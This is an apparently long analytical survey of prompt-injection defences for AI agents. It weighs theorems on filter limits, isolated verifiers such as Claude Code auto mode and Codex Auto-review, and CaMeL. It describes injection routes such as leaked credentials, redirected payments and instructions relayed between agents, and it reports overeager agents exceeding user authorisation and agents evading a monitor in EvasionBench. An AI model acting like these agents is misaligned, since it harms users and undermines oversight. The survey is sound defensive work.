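The theorem needs a specially constructed model, M′, which recovers the random choices behind a prompt and searches them for a puzzle. Ordinary models don't do this. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) defend the construction by arguing that an outside party may have to filter a model without seeing its weights, so the filter should work for any model. They add that M′ shares no secret with the attacker, so any user could trigger it.

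This is a reasonable concern for a regulator who distrusts a model's developer. It matters less for prompt injection, where the attacker controls a web page or an email and has to use the existing generator. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes from a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, states that the theorem does not show that any particular deployed model is breakable. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) described the result as holding for any filter-based system, which is far more than the theorem establishes.

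The speed condition also excludes many verifiers. Suppose ε is one half and the model takes t = 1,000,000 sequential steps. Then t^ε is 1,000, and the theorem covers filters that take far fewer steps than that. A verifier that takes 100,000 steps, a tenth as many as the model, would take far too many for the theorem to apply. This is only an illustration, because the theorem describes what happens as t grows and sets no threshold for particular models. Ball and colleagues support their assumption by comparing Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, to much larger models such as GPT-5, but that difference in size may not be the kind of gap the proof requires.

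The theorem does not cover a verifier with the same computing resources as the generator. Such a verifier can do the t squarings itself, so the puzzle does not hide the message from it. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that the theorem does not rule out an equally powerful filter, although inputs designed for that filter might still fool it.

This argument is nearly the opposite of the shared-weakness argument. The attack in the theorem succeeds because the generator can do something that the verifier can't. Making the verifier more like the generator would close that gap, but by the shared-weakness argument, it would also help one text defeat both. A designer who took both arguments seriously would want a verifier with at least the generator's capacity but different weaknesses.

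A verifier as capable as the generator is still useful against prompt injection. ActGuard worked well against standard attacks even when GPT-4o-mini checked its own actions. Ball and colleagues concentrate on weaker filters because a developer could use an equally capable filter instead of the untrusted model, and because that filter would itself need to be aligned. These reasons matter little here, since the generator may be trustworthy until it reads the attacker's text, and the verifier does a different job.

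Other theorems in the two papers cover stronger filters, with different restrictions. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model publishes a public key for attackers to use, the disguised prompts can evade any polynomial-time filter, including one as powerful as the model. Both versions require the model to cooperate actively with the attacker.

A separate theorem concerns filters that check outputs, and it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It applies when the harm in an output appears only after the outside world has done more computation than the filter can. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Posting an email address in a comment section is easy to recognise, while sending a registration form to a forged address is harder because the verifier lacks information about the right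 address, and more computing time would not supply it.

The experiments by Ball and colleagues add little support for the speed argument. The researchers ran 1,097 jailbreak prompts past two small guard models. Llama Guard 2 let 34% through and ShieldGemma 79%. When the prompts were encoded, Llama Guard 2 let through 66% to 88%, depending on the encoding, and ShieldGemma 78% to 92%. These simple encodings take very little computation to undo, so the guards probably missed the prompts because they lacked the skill or training to decode them. One of the generators in the study, with 3 billion parameters, was also smaller than Llama Guard 2, which has 8 billion. Quanta Magazine reports that a related attack by Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues got forbidden answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. A mismatch in abilities is therefore a practical concern, though better training of the filter might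 reduce it.

### The inseparability argument

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) come closest to a formal version of the argument that a verifier has the generator's weakness. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, they argue from the design of language models in general, without relying on cryptography or a specially built model.

They define a prompted action model as five things, (Σ, d, E, f, A). Σ is the vocabulary of tokens. The embedding function E turns each token into a list of d numbers, which are the same whoever wrote the token. The function f turns a sequence of these lists into probabilities over A, the set of possible actions, which includes tool calls and refusals as well as ordinary text.

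The input is s || u, where s is the trusted instructions and u is untrusted text. Pant and colleagues want the model to have a property they call semantic-faithful control. In slightly simplified notation, it is

if u ≡ u′, then C(s || u) = C(s || u′)

where C stands for the model's probabilities for control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or authorise a tool call. The symbol ≡ means that two texts have the same content for the purposes of the task. Under this property, an attacker could not change a decision merely by encoding a text differently or adding meaningless characters. For a verifier, s contains the checking rules, u contains the material to check, and the control decision is whether to accept.

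The proof has three parts.

1. **Origin.** The model's internal representations do not always reveal whether text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two distributions of representations are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even a perfect classifier would be wrong 5% of the time.
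2. **Exposure.** A language model reaches a decision by adding up weighted contributions from earlier tokens, and some of those tokens are untrusted. If their weights were all zero, the model could not use the material at all.
3. **Coverage.** A text has a vast or infinite number of equivalent versions, and training can include only some of them. Correct decisions on those versions do not guarantee correct decisions on the rest.

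Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside this shared pipeline can guarantee semantic-faithful control for every input.

The part about origin depends on Pant and colleagues' assumption that trusted and untrusted text still overlap deep in the network. Individual tokens clearly overlap, since between 62% and 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages, depending on the model's tokeniser. In deeper layers, though, a token's representation also reflects its position and context. To support their assumption, Pant and colleagues measured the distance between trusted and untrusted text in Llama 3.1 8B and found that it peaked in an early-middle layer and then declined. But their measure, maximum mean discrepancy, can be small even for distributions that don't overlap at all, so the result leaves the assumption open.

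The coverage argument shows that finite training cannot certify a model, which is weaker than showing that the model will fail. Yet the proof's final step concludes that the property does fail on some version of a text that the model was not trained on. A verifier that rejects everything is a counterexample. It can have the same architecture and the same limited training, and it satisfies the property perfectly, though it is useless. The proof does support the abstract's more careful claim that nobody can guarantee perfect prevention by these means.

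A system can also have semantic-faithful control without resisting injection, or the reverse. An agent that obeys every injected command, however the attacker encodes it, has semantic-faithful control because it treats equivalent texts alike. A verifier that rejects harmless pages in unusual encodings lacks semantic-faithful control, even if no attack ever gets past it.

### From "not perfect" to a rate

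Even if the theorem is right that every language model can fail on some text, the rate at which the same text defeats both the generator and the verifier could be almost anything. If one text in a million hijacks the generator and a different one in a million fools the verifier, the joint rate is zero. If the same text does both, the joint rate is one in a million. The theorem would also hold if 30% of attacks did both.

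Pant and colleagues derive that when an attacker has a limited computing budget, the error in telling trusted from untrusted sequences is at least ½(1 − δ), where δ is the smallest total variation distance the attacker can achieve. They give no value for δ, so this minimum could be very small. If δ were 0.9999, it would be 0.005%. The bound also concerns only mistakes about where a text came from, and a verifier can make such a mistake and still reject a harmful action.

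Their own test shows that a model can be exposed to an injection attack without failing. They tried five attack techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Both models refused every time, although the injected text changed the length and framing of some answers, which suggests that it influenced the computation.

The possibility of failure matters more when an attacker can search for the texts that cause it, which was Willison's point about the last 1%. The theorem puts no limit on how many attempts that search takes, since an attack found after ten attempts and one found after ten billion both prove that prevention is imperfect. The length of the search has to be measured, and Nasr and colleagues tested it on twelve published defences.

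Pant and colleagues see value in imperfect defences. They compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow, in which an attacker gets a computer to run data as if it were code. Engineers took about three decades to contain that problem, by layering defences that attackers could bypass individually. In this comparison, a guard model is one such layer.

The theorem also explicitly excludes systems where separate networks process trusted and untrusted text, where the architecture blocks untrusted tokens from influencing control decisions, or where a mechanism outside the model makes those decisions. A generator and a language-model verifier are two pipelines, so the theorem applies to each separately and not directly to the pair. It applies to the verifier only if untrusted text reaches it. A verifier that sees only the user's request and the proposed action gives an attacker much less to vary,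 although the action's arguments may still contain the attacker's words.

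## Keeping the verifier away from the attacker's text

Some designers accept that any language model can fall for an injection but still use one as the verifier. They focus on controlling what it reads, which they consider more important than its weights. A checker that never sees the poisoned page has no injected instructions to follow, even if it is the same model as the generator.

Let u be the user's request, d the untrusted text, and a the action that the generator proposes after reading both. A verifier that reads everything bases its verdict V on all three, so an attacker can keep rewording d until the verdict changes. An isolated verifier bases its verdict on u and a alone, which gives

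V ⊥ d | u, a

For a given request and proposed action, the wording of the injected text doesn't affect the verdict. The attacker can still influence the action by hijacking the generator, but the action has to both achieve the attacker's goal and look acceptable to a checker that sees the user's request. In the browser example, the hidden text can be worded in many ways, but they all lead to a comment containing the user's email address. If the verifier rejects that comment whenever the user has asked for a summary, rewording the page doesn't help the attacker.

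The protection is incomplete, because the action may carry the attacker's words or do harm while looking acceptable.

### What the verifiers read

The agent in Google's Chrome browser has an isolated verifier called the User Alignment Critic. As Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, a planning model reads web pages and proposes actions, and the critic checks each one before the browser carries it out. Google built both with Gemini, so the design relies on giving them different inputs. The critic sees only metadata about the action and judges whether it serves the user's stated goal. If the critic rejects an action, it sends feedback and the planner can try again, and repeated failures can return control to the user.

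Parker says that nobody can poison the critic "directly from the web". An attacker may still be able to reach it indirectly, because the planner has read the page and chooses the action. If the metadata includes a link or a message that the planner wrote, it could contain the attacker's words. Parker does not list what the metadata contains or give attack success rates, so it is hard to tell how well the critic works. Chrome also uses another classifier to check every page for injections, and the agent is meant to ask the user before it makes a purchase or sends a message.

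Anthropic made a similar choice for its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent originally asked users to approve each command or file change, and they approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier, a language model prompted to allow or block an action. Ordinary software allows edits inside the user's project and actions that only read files. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands and web requests.

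The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results. Anthropic describes removing those results as the main defence against injection at this layer. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to do so. The classifier can judge that call without seeing the file, because the user never asked for passwords to go to an outside address.

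The system also removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input, so that the agent can't use it to lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. This partly blocks the relay route, in which a hijacked generator passes the attacker's text along. But an attack can still be relayed when an agent delegates work to a subagent. The subagent's classifier sees the parent agent's instruction where it would normally see the user's message, so a hijacked parent could make the attacker's request look like the user's. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when an agent delegates, while it can still compare the instruction with what the user asked for.

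*PlanGuard*, by Gong and Deng (2026), isolates a planner instead of a judge. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a separate model works out which actions the task should need:

S = P(I, T)

Here P is the planner, I is the user's instruction, T is the set of tool definitions and S is the resulting list of expected actions. Whenever the agent proposes an action, software compares it with the list.

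- If the action is identical to one on the list, it goes ahead.
- If it uses a tool that is not on the list, the software blocks it.
- If it uses a listed tool with different arguments, a second model, the Intent Verifier, decides whether the difference is harmless.

Gong and Deng tested this on the 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections against agents that use tools. They used one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, for the agent and every part of the defence. They told the agent to carry out any command it found in a tool result, so that its own refusals would not hide the effect of the defence. The defence cut the attack success rate from 72.8% to zero, with false alarms on 1.49% of harmless cases. Since the agent and the defence had the same weights, the protection must have come from the planner's inputs and the rule that enforced its list.

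The benchmark suits this defence very well, though. Its attacks mostly call for tools that the user's task doesn't need, and the software blocks those without using a model. The list and the software alone also let no attacks succeed, but they raised false alarms on 27% of harmless cases in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. The Intent Verifier cut these to about 1% and 3%. It probably faced few real attacks, so the result shows that it is good at allowing harmless differences but doesn't show whether it is hard to fool.

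The Intent Verifier is also less isolated than the planner, because it reads the agent's reasoning and the arguments of the proposed action. Gong and Deng acknowledge that an attacker could try to send it a message inside an argument. They expect this to fail because the agent would have to copy a complex text exactly and because fields such as dates and currency amounts have strict formats. But the agent's reasoning has no strict format, since it is free text written by a model that the attacker may already control. Gong and Deng did not test an attacker who adapted to the defence.

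OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a verifier that reads much more. Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits the files and network addresses it can reach, and it must ask for approval before doing anything outside it. Since April 2026, users have been able to let a second agent, Auto-review, answer those requests. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) justify using a separate reviewer by pointing to the agents' different jobs. The main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat the approval request as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

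According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer typically sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. An injection in a tool result can therefore reach the reviewer as well as the agent.

| Verifier | From the user | Generator's prose | Tool results and page text | Proposed action |
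|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's User Alignment Critic | Stated goal | No | No unfiltered web content | Metadata only |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Messages | No | No | Yes, with earlier tool calls |
| PlanGuard's planner | Instruction | No | No | No |
| PlanGuard's Intent Verifier | Instruction | Reasoning before the action | Not directly | Yes |
| Codex Auto-review | Messages | Visible updates only | Relevant outputs | Yes, with relevant earlier calls |

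### How much auto mode misses

Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word verdict and errs towards blocking. If the verdict is to block, the same model processes the same material again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
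| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The system blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can reduce false alarms but cannot catch anything the first stage missed. Anthropic accepted roughly three times as many missed leaks to cut false alarms to about a twentieth. That tradeoff is reasonable for a tool that people use all day, but a designer worried mainly about attackers might choose differently.

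The overeager actions came from real sessions in which the agent was working towards the user's goal but went beyond what the user had authorised. The 17% is about nine of the 52, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise overwriting the project's shared history. An attacker whose text never reaches the classifier could still benefit from this kind of mistake if the user's request was loose enough to seem to cover the harmful action.

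None of the three sets consisted of agents that an injection had hijacked. The synthetic leaks come closest, since sending private data to an outsider is a common goal of injection. So 5.7% is a rough estimate of the second factor in a joint attack, the chance that the verifier passes the result, when the attacker hasn't tried to choose an action the verifier would accept.

A hijacked agent may also get more than one try. When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent why and lets it continue, until it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in the session. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of passing, at least one would pass 16% of the time in three attempts and 69% of the time in 20. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because the classifier will probably reject a leak similar to one it has already rejected, but the agent may use the reason it was given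 to improve its next attempt.

OpenAI's figures for Auto-review, its less isolated reviewer, look at least as good. Trębacz and colleagues report that it rejected 99.3% of synthetic injection cases in which the agent would have run remote code, leaked secrets or uploaded data. The rate fell to 90.2% when they included deletions and tampering, although they judged many of the additional misses not serious enough to block. Auto-review also rejected 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Each company wrote its own tests, so we can't tell from these figures which verifier is better. Still, a verifier can read tool results and reject nearly all the injections in a standard test, as ActGuard's did. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people and automated attackers have misled Auto-review into approving commands the user had not authorised, and they don't expect such systems ever to offer firm guarantees.

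Testing whether inputs matter more than weights requires varying the inputs while keeping the model the same. Anthropic did this while designing auto mode but did not publish the numbers. When the classifier also received the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on the overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that the extra material made the record harder to follow and let the agent's own account influence the verdict more. When the classifier received only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The inputs clearly affected the results, but the test was of overeager agents, and no comparable experiment with injections is available for any of these products.

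### More context of the right kind

Auto mode later improved, mainly because Anthropic gave its classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The change followed a two-week exercise, which Anthropic reported in August 2026, with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, then shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld others. On the withheld attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

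Telling the classifier whether a repository is public is consistent with hiding tool results from it. The text of a web page comes from whoever wrote the page, but software can look up whether a repository is public, and an attacker who plants text in a file usually can't change that. The classifier needs this information because the same upload may be routine if it goes to a team's private repository and a serious leak if it goes to a public one. It can't tell these apart from the command alone, and relying on the agent's explanation would be dangerous.

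Zheng and colleagues found something similar with out-of-date company records, where a second source of information helped much more than a second model. Isolation is perhaps better described as keeping anything the attacker can write away from the verifier than as giving the verifier less to read.

### The commissioned comparison with Codex

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode. Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each. The scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, included data theft, financial fraud and phishing.

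| Agent | Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Recent Claude models | No permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full access, no review | 19.03% |

The isolated verifier had the better result, but this comparison can't show that keeping tool results from a verifier helps, because the generators were already refusing almost every attack. Claude without permission checks had an average attack success rate of 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. That left the classifier with almost nothing to stop. In terms of the joint probability, the first factor was close to zero, so the test could hardly measure the second.

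The Codex rows give more information about a verifier. Attacks succeeded 137 times in 720 with full access and 42 times with Auto-review, about 31% as many. This ratio doesn't cleanly measure the reviewer's misses, because full access also removes the sandbox. Auto-review also checks only actions that need approval, so some of the 42 attacks may have succeeded through actions it never reviewed.

The attacks were also optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. It is hard to guess which models this favoured. Attacks built against one Claude model may carry over better to other Claude models, but Anthropic may also have trained the newer ones to resist whatever worked on the older one. The test used Codex as it stood on 17 July. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which Anthropic acknowledges could change the results.

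After zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4% if the attempts were independent. But they were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios. If a scenario tends to work either every time or never, the more cautious limit is about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. Willison, commenting the next day, wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a harmful step presented as part of a software package's normal set-up.

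### When a person is the other verifier

People are a natural comparison for auto mode, which took over their job of approving commands. They are also as independent of a language model as a verifier can be, because their origin and training are different. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

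| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught 89% and the testers caught 13.6%. The testers also grew less careful, catching about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change.

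The column of commands that auto mode allowed matters more for a system that uses both. The testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked (14.6%), but only six of the 116 that it missed (5.2%). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. The gap is unlikely to be chance. Some commands probably look harmless to almost any person or model because they give little sign of what they will do.

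So adding a person to auto mode would have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110. A more attentive person might have done much better, since these testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. The commands were also not injections, and nobody designed them to get past either check. The study is good evidence that checks with independent origins don't necessarily make independent mistakes, but it isn't good evidence of how much their mistakes would overlap in an attack.

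Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but points out that the 11% it missed in the controlled study still gets through.

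### Harm without an instruction

Less than three weeks after the announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode. The attack led it to execute malicious code in three of five runs, and a variant worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. Crosley reports these counts in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* and notes Rehberger's caution that they are too small to give a general success rate. But ten successes in 15 runs show that the zero in the commissioned test does not hold for every kind of attack.

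*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) first discussed the attack in the context of prompt injection. A reader objected, and a few days later Willison agreed that it was not a classic case, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the attacker's site. Willison now calls it a "confused environment attack". The attacker arranged the agent's surroundings so that reasonable-looking work had a harmful result.

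Auto mode's isolation therefore worked as designed, and the classifier received no instructions from the attacker to approve anything. It approved the steps because they looked like ordinary work. This is an extreme form of the plausible-action route, since even the generator did not need to be hijacked.

Crosley attributes the failure to the classifier judging actions one at a time, when the harm came from their combination. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the classifier sees the agent's earlier tool calls and could in principle consider them together. However, it does not see what those calls returned. Showing it the results might not have been enough, since the agent had them and still took the steps.

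The missing context may also have caused a second problem. In a few runs, Claude noticed that something had gone wrong and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Stopping a running process can be destructive, and the classifier did not receive the tool results that revealed the attack or the agent's explanation. Judged only by the user's messages and the command, stopping the program may well have looked more dangerous than running it.

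Agents can also find acceptable-looking actions with no attacker involved. Crosley describes EvasionBench, a set of 50 tasks that each require an operation a monitor forbids. Agents that knew about the monitor and were under only ordinary pressure to finish got around it in up to 88% of tasks when given three attempts. If an agent can do this just to finish a task, a hijacked one could presumably do it for an attacker. Hiding the attacker's text from the verifier does not prevent this, because the generator does the searching and the verifier sees only the final version of the action.

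Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative", meaning it did not treat the attack as a vulnerability to fix. According to Crosley, the company's position is that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and nobody should expect a classifier to catch a determined attacker's chain of individually harmless steps. The real boundary, in the company's view, is operating-system isolation combined with control over network traffic. Rehberger finds this hard to reconcile with publicising an attack success rate of zero. Crosley thinks both statements can be true, but that Anthropic should never have marketed the number as a property of the product.

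Both views have some merit. The August announcement warned that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and advised users to review important changes to live systems themselves. But it also reported the zero under a heading about reducing prompt injection risk, and made auto mode the default for people who may not have read as far as the warning. In early September, Anthropic narrowed what auto mode approves without asking. Crosley points out that the release notes do not claim the changes would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

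### What a verifier loses by not looking

An isolated verifier often cannot determine where a value came from. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that tries to cancel a computing job using an identifier the user never mentioned. The agent may have found the identifier by looking up the user's jobs, or it may have invented one. The tool results would show which happened, but Anthropic's classifier does not receive them. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for resistance to injection.

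The classifier's instructions deal with the uncertainty by having it treat everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This works when a wrong guess would be destructive and the user is available to confirm. It is much less practical when the user has deliberately left the details to outside content, as people often do when they ask an agent to follow a project's documentation or reply to whoever sent an email.

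Gong and Deng acknowledge the same limit in PlanGuard, using the example request "Pay the bill in the email". The planner can predict that the agent will need to make a payment, but not the amount or the account, because it has never seen the email. If the attacker has changed the account number, the agent will propose the expected payment, but to an account the planner could not have predicted. The Intent Verifier then has to decide whether the difference is harmless, with nothing reliable to compare the account number with.

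ActGuard instead lets its verifier read the passage that supplied an address or account number, which exposes the verifier to the attacker's text. The verifier would probably still pass a forged number on a convincing bill. Reading the attacker's text helps a verifier notice when it looks suspicious but also gives the text a chance to persuade it, which is where isolation helps. Neither approach catches a false value in otherwise ordinary text unless the verifier has another source for the true value.

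Isolation also requires that the verifier's remaining inputs be trustworthy. All these verifiers judge actions against the user's request, but an attacker can sometimes get the user to deliver the attack. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like a routine task but included instructions to steal the employee's credentials. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. The exercise predated auto mode, but Anthropic concludes that a classifier has nothing unusual to catch if the user typed the instruction, and this applies to any check based on the user's intent. Only limits on which files the agent can read and where it can send data would have helped.

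Losing track of where information came from may be easier to fix than depending on the user. A verifier can learn that an account number came from an email without reading the email. Software could record the source of each value and pass the verifier only a label, such as "from an email" or "typed by the user", in words the attacker cannot choose. The verifier could then ask for confirmation whenever a payment goes to an account that appears only in outside text. Parker says Chrome's critic was partly inspired by CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that tracks the sources of values in this way. Software that keeps such labels can also apply the payment rule itself, without relying on a model.

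## Replacing the model's judgement with rules enforced by code

Software can apply a rule about unfamiliar accounts without using a language model, so no wording in an email can change the result. Designers who favour this approach still use language models to plan and to read, but they don't let a model that has read untrusted text decide which actions go ahead.

### Two models and a controller

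*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes one of the first designs of this kind. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them and carries out the actions.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model issues an instruction to fetch the email, and the controller stores the text under a name such as $VAR1. The next instruction is to summarize $VAR1, so the controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the output as $VAR2. The last instruction is to display $VAR2. The privileged model refers to the email only by name and never reads its text.

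In the browser example, the hidden text would reach only the quarantined model, which cannot post comments. The attacker could still corrupt the summary, or use it to persuade the user to paste private data into the attacker's website. Willison called the design "pretty bad", because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. One programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would also undo the protection.

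The design had another flaw, which researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out and Willison (2025) acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The quarantined model supplies values that the actions use, even though it doesn't choose the actions. If the user wants to send Bob a document and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, the quarantined model has to find the address. An injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, and the system then sends the document there.

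### CaMeL and a redirected payment

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed in 2025, adds a check on those values. Willison's example is an email recipient, but the same steps apply to a payment. Suppose a user asks the assistant to pay the plumber's bill in their latest email, and the email contains an injection with the attacker's account number.

1. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
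2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches a label that records where the text came from.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and, because of the injection, returns the attacker's account number. The amount and the account number both inherit the email's label.
4. Before making the payment, the interpreter applies a policy to the values and their labels. In this example, the policy allows payments only to accounts that the user has saved or typed. The attacker's account is neither, so the interpreter stops and asks the user.

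A value computed from others carries all their labels:

L(f(x, y)) = L(x) ∪ L(y)

The attacker can therefore choose the account number but cannot remove its label, however the quarantined model rewrites the text.

If the injection had instead told the assistant to forward the user's inbox, it would have failed even without a policy, because the program has no step that forwards email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted content can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add new ones. An attack that changes the account number doesn't alter the program, so only the policy can stop it.

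A badly written policy would let some attacks through. If it checks only the recipient, an injection could raise the amount on a bill from a saved payee. If it accepts any account number sent from the plumber's address, a payment could go to an attacker who had broken into the plumber's mailbox. Willison has been involved in application security for two decades and still finds such policies hard to get right, so he is nervous about asking users to think about them. Asking for confirmation more often is not a safe substitute, because people who see many requests tend to approve them, as Anthropic's testers did.

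False data can also pass through a correct program when there is no attacker. In some of the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, an agent could not find records for the requested machine or dates and returned records for similar ones instead. The program used those records as if they were the ones requested, because the planner had written it before the agent replied.

### How many tasks CaMeL can still complete

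In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues reported tests of CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. They adapted AgentDojo to this setting and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. They used no policies, so the results measure the effect of fixing the plan in advance, not the effect of the kind of check that caught the false account number.

CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1% to 0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6% to 0.4%). GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so these attacks were too weak to show how much CaMeL would help the newest models.

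CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points on 112 tasks about managing industrial equipment. The drop was smaller, at 13.4 points, for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that the restrictions hinder models less when they plan well.

Other tests found larger losses in usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but when there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while the competing defence completed 59. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with four models on its own benchmark. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks.

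On the same benchmark, ActGuard completed nearly half its tasks under attack and stopped almost all the attacks, with a weaker agent model than the best ones Li and colleagues tried. For these tasks and fixed attacks, the language-model verifier was clearly more useful than CaMeL, even though it read the attacker's text. CaMeL's defence would be harder for an adaptive attacker to overcome, since it doesn't depend on recognising the wording of an attack. But CaMeL completed no tasks, so it offered about the same security as not using an assistant.

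AgentDyn is hard for CaMeL because all 60 of its tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing something new. For example, a checkout page may contain a legitimate instruction to log in first, which the agent needs to follow. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such replanning, so results on AgentDojo can make a fixed plan look more practical than it is.

A planner can prepare for some surprises by writing more branches. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the plans for operating a computer averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, while CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo averaged about five tool calls and four branches. About 24 of those 40 branches depended on a language model's answer. If the model bases that answer on the screen, an attacker who controls part of the screen may be able to choose which branch runs. The attacker still can't add an action to the plan, but more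 branches give them more actions to choose from.

### Untrusted text that passes between agents

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one protected agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of some job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the database holding those details contained an injection.

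The first agent fetched the records without its planner reading them. The coordinating agent had its quarantined model summarise them, then put the summary into a message to the notification agent. That agent treated the message as a request from its user. Its planner therefore read the injection as a trusted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the text became trusted when it passed from one to the next. Every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL in the larger test used this route. An extended version, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against it with any of the five models. Its average completion rate on the industrial tasks was 3.2 percentage points lower than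 ordinary CaMeL's.

### Letting through only numbers and fixed choices

CaMeL's planner receives no information from untrusted text, so it adapts poorly to unexpected situations. Jacob and colleagues relax this restriction with type-directed privilege separation, which lets the model that selects actions receive numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list.

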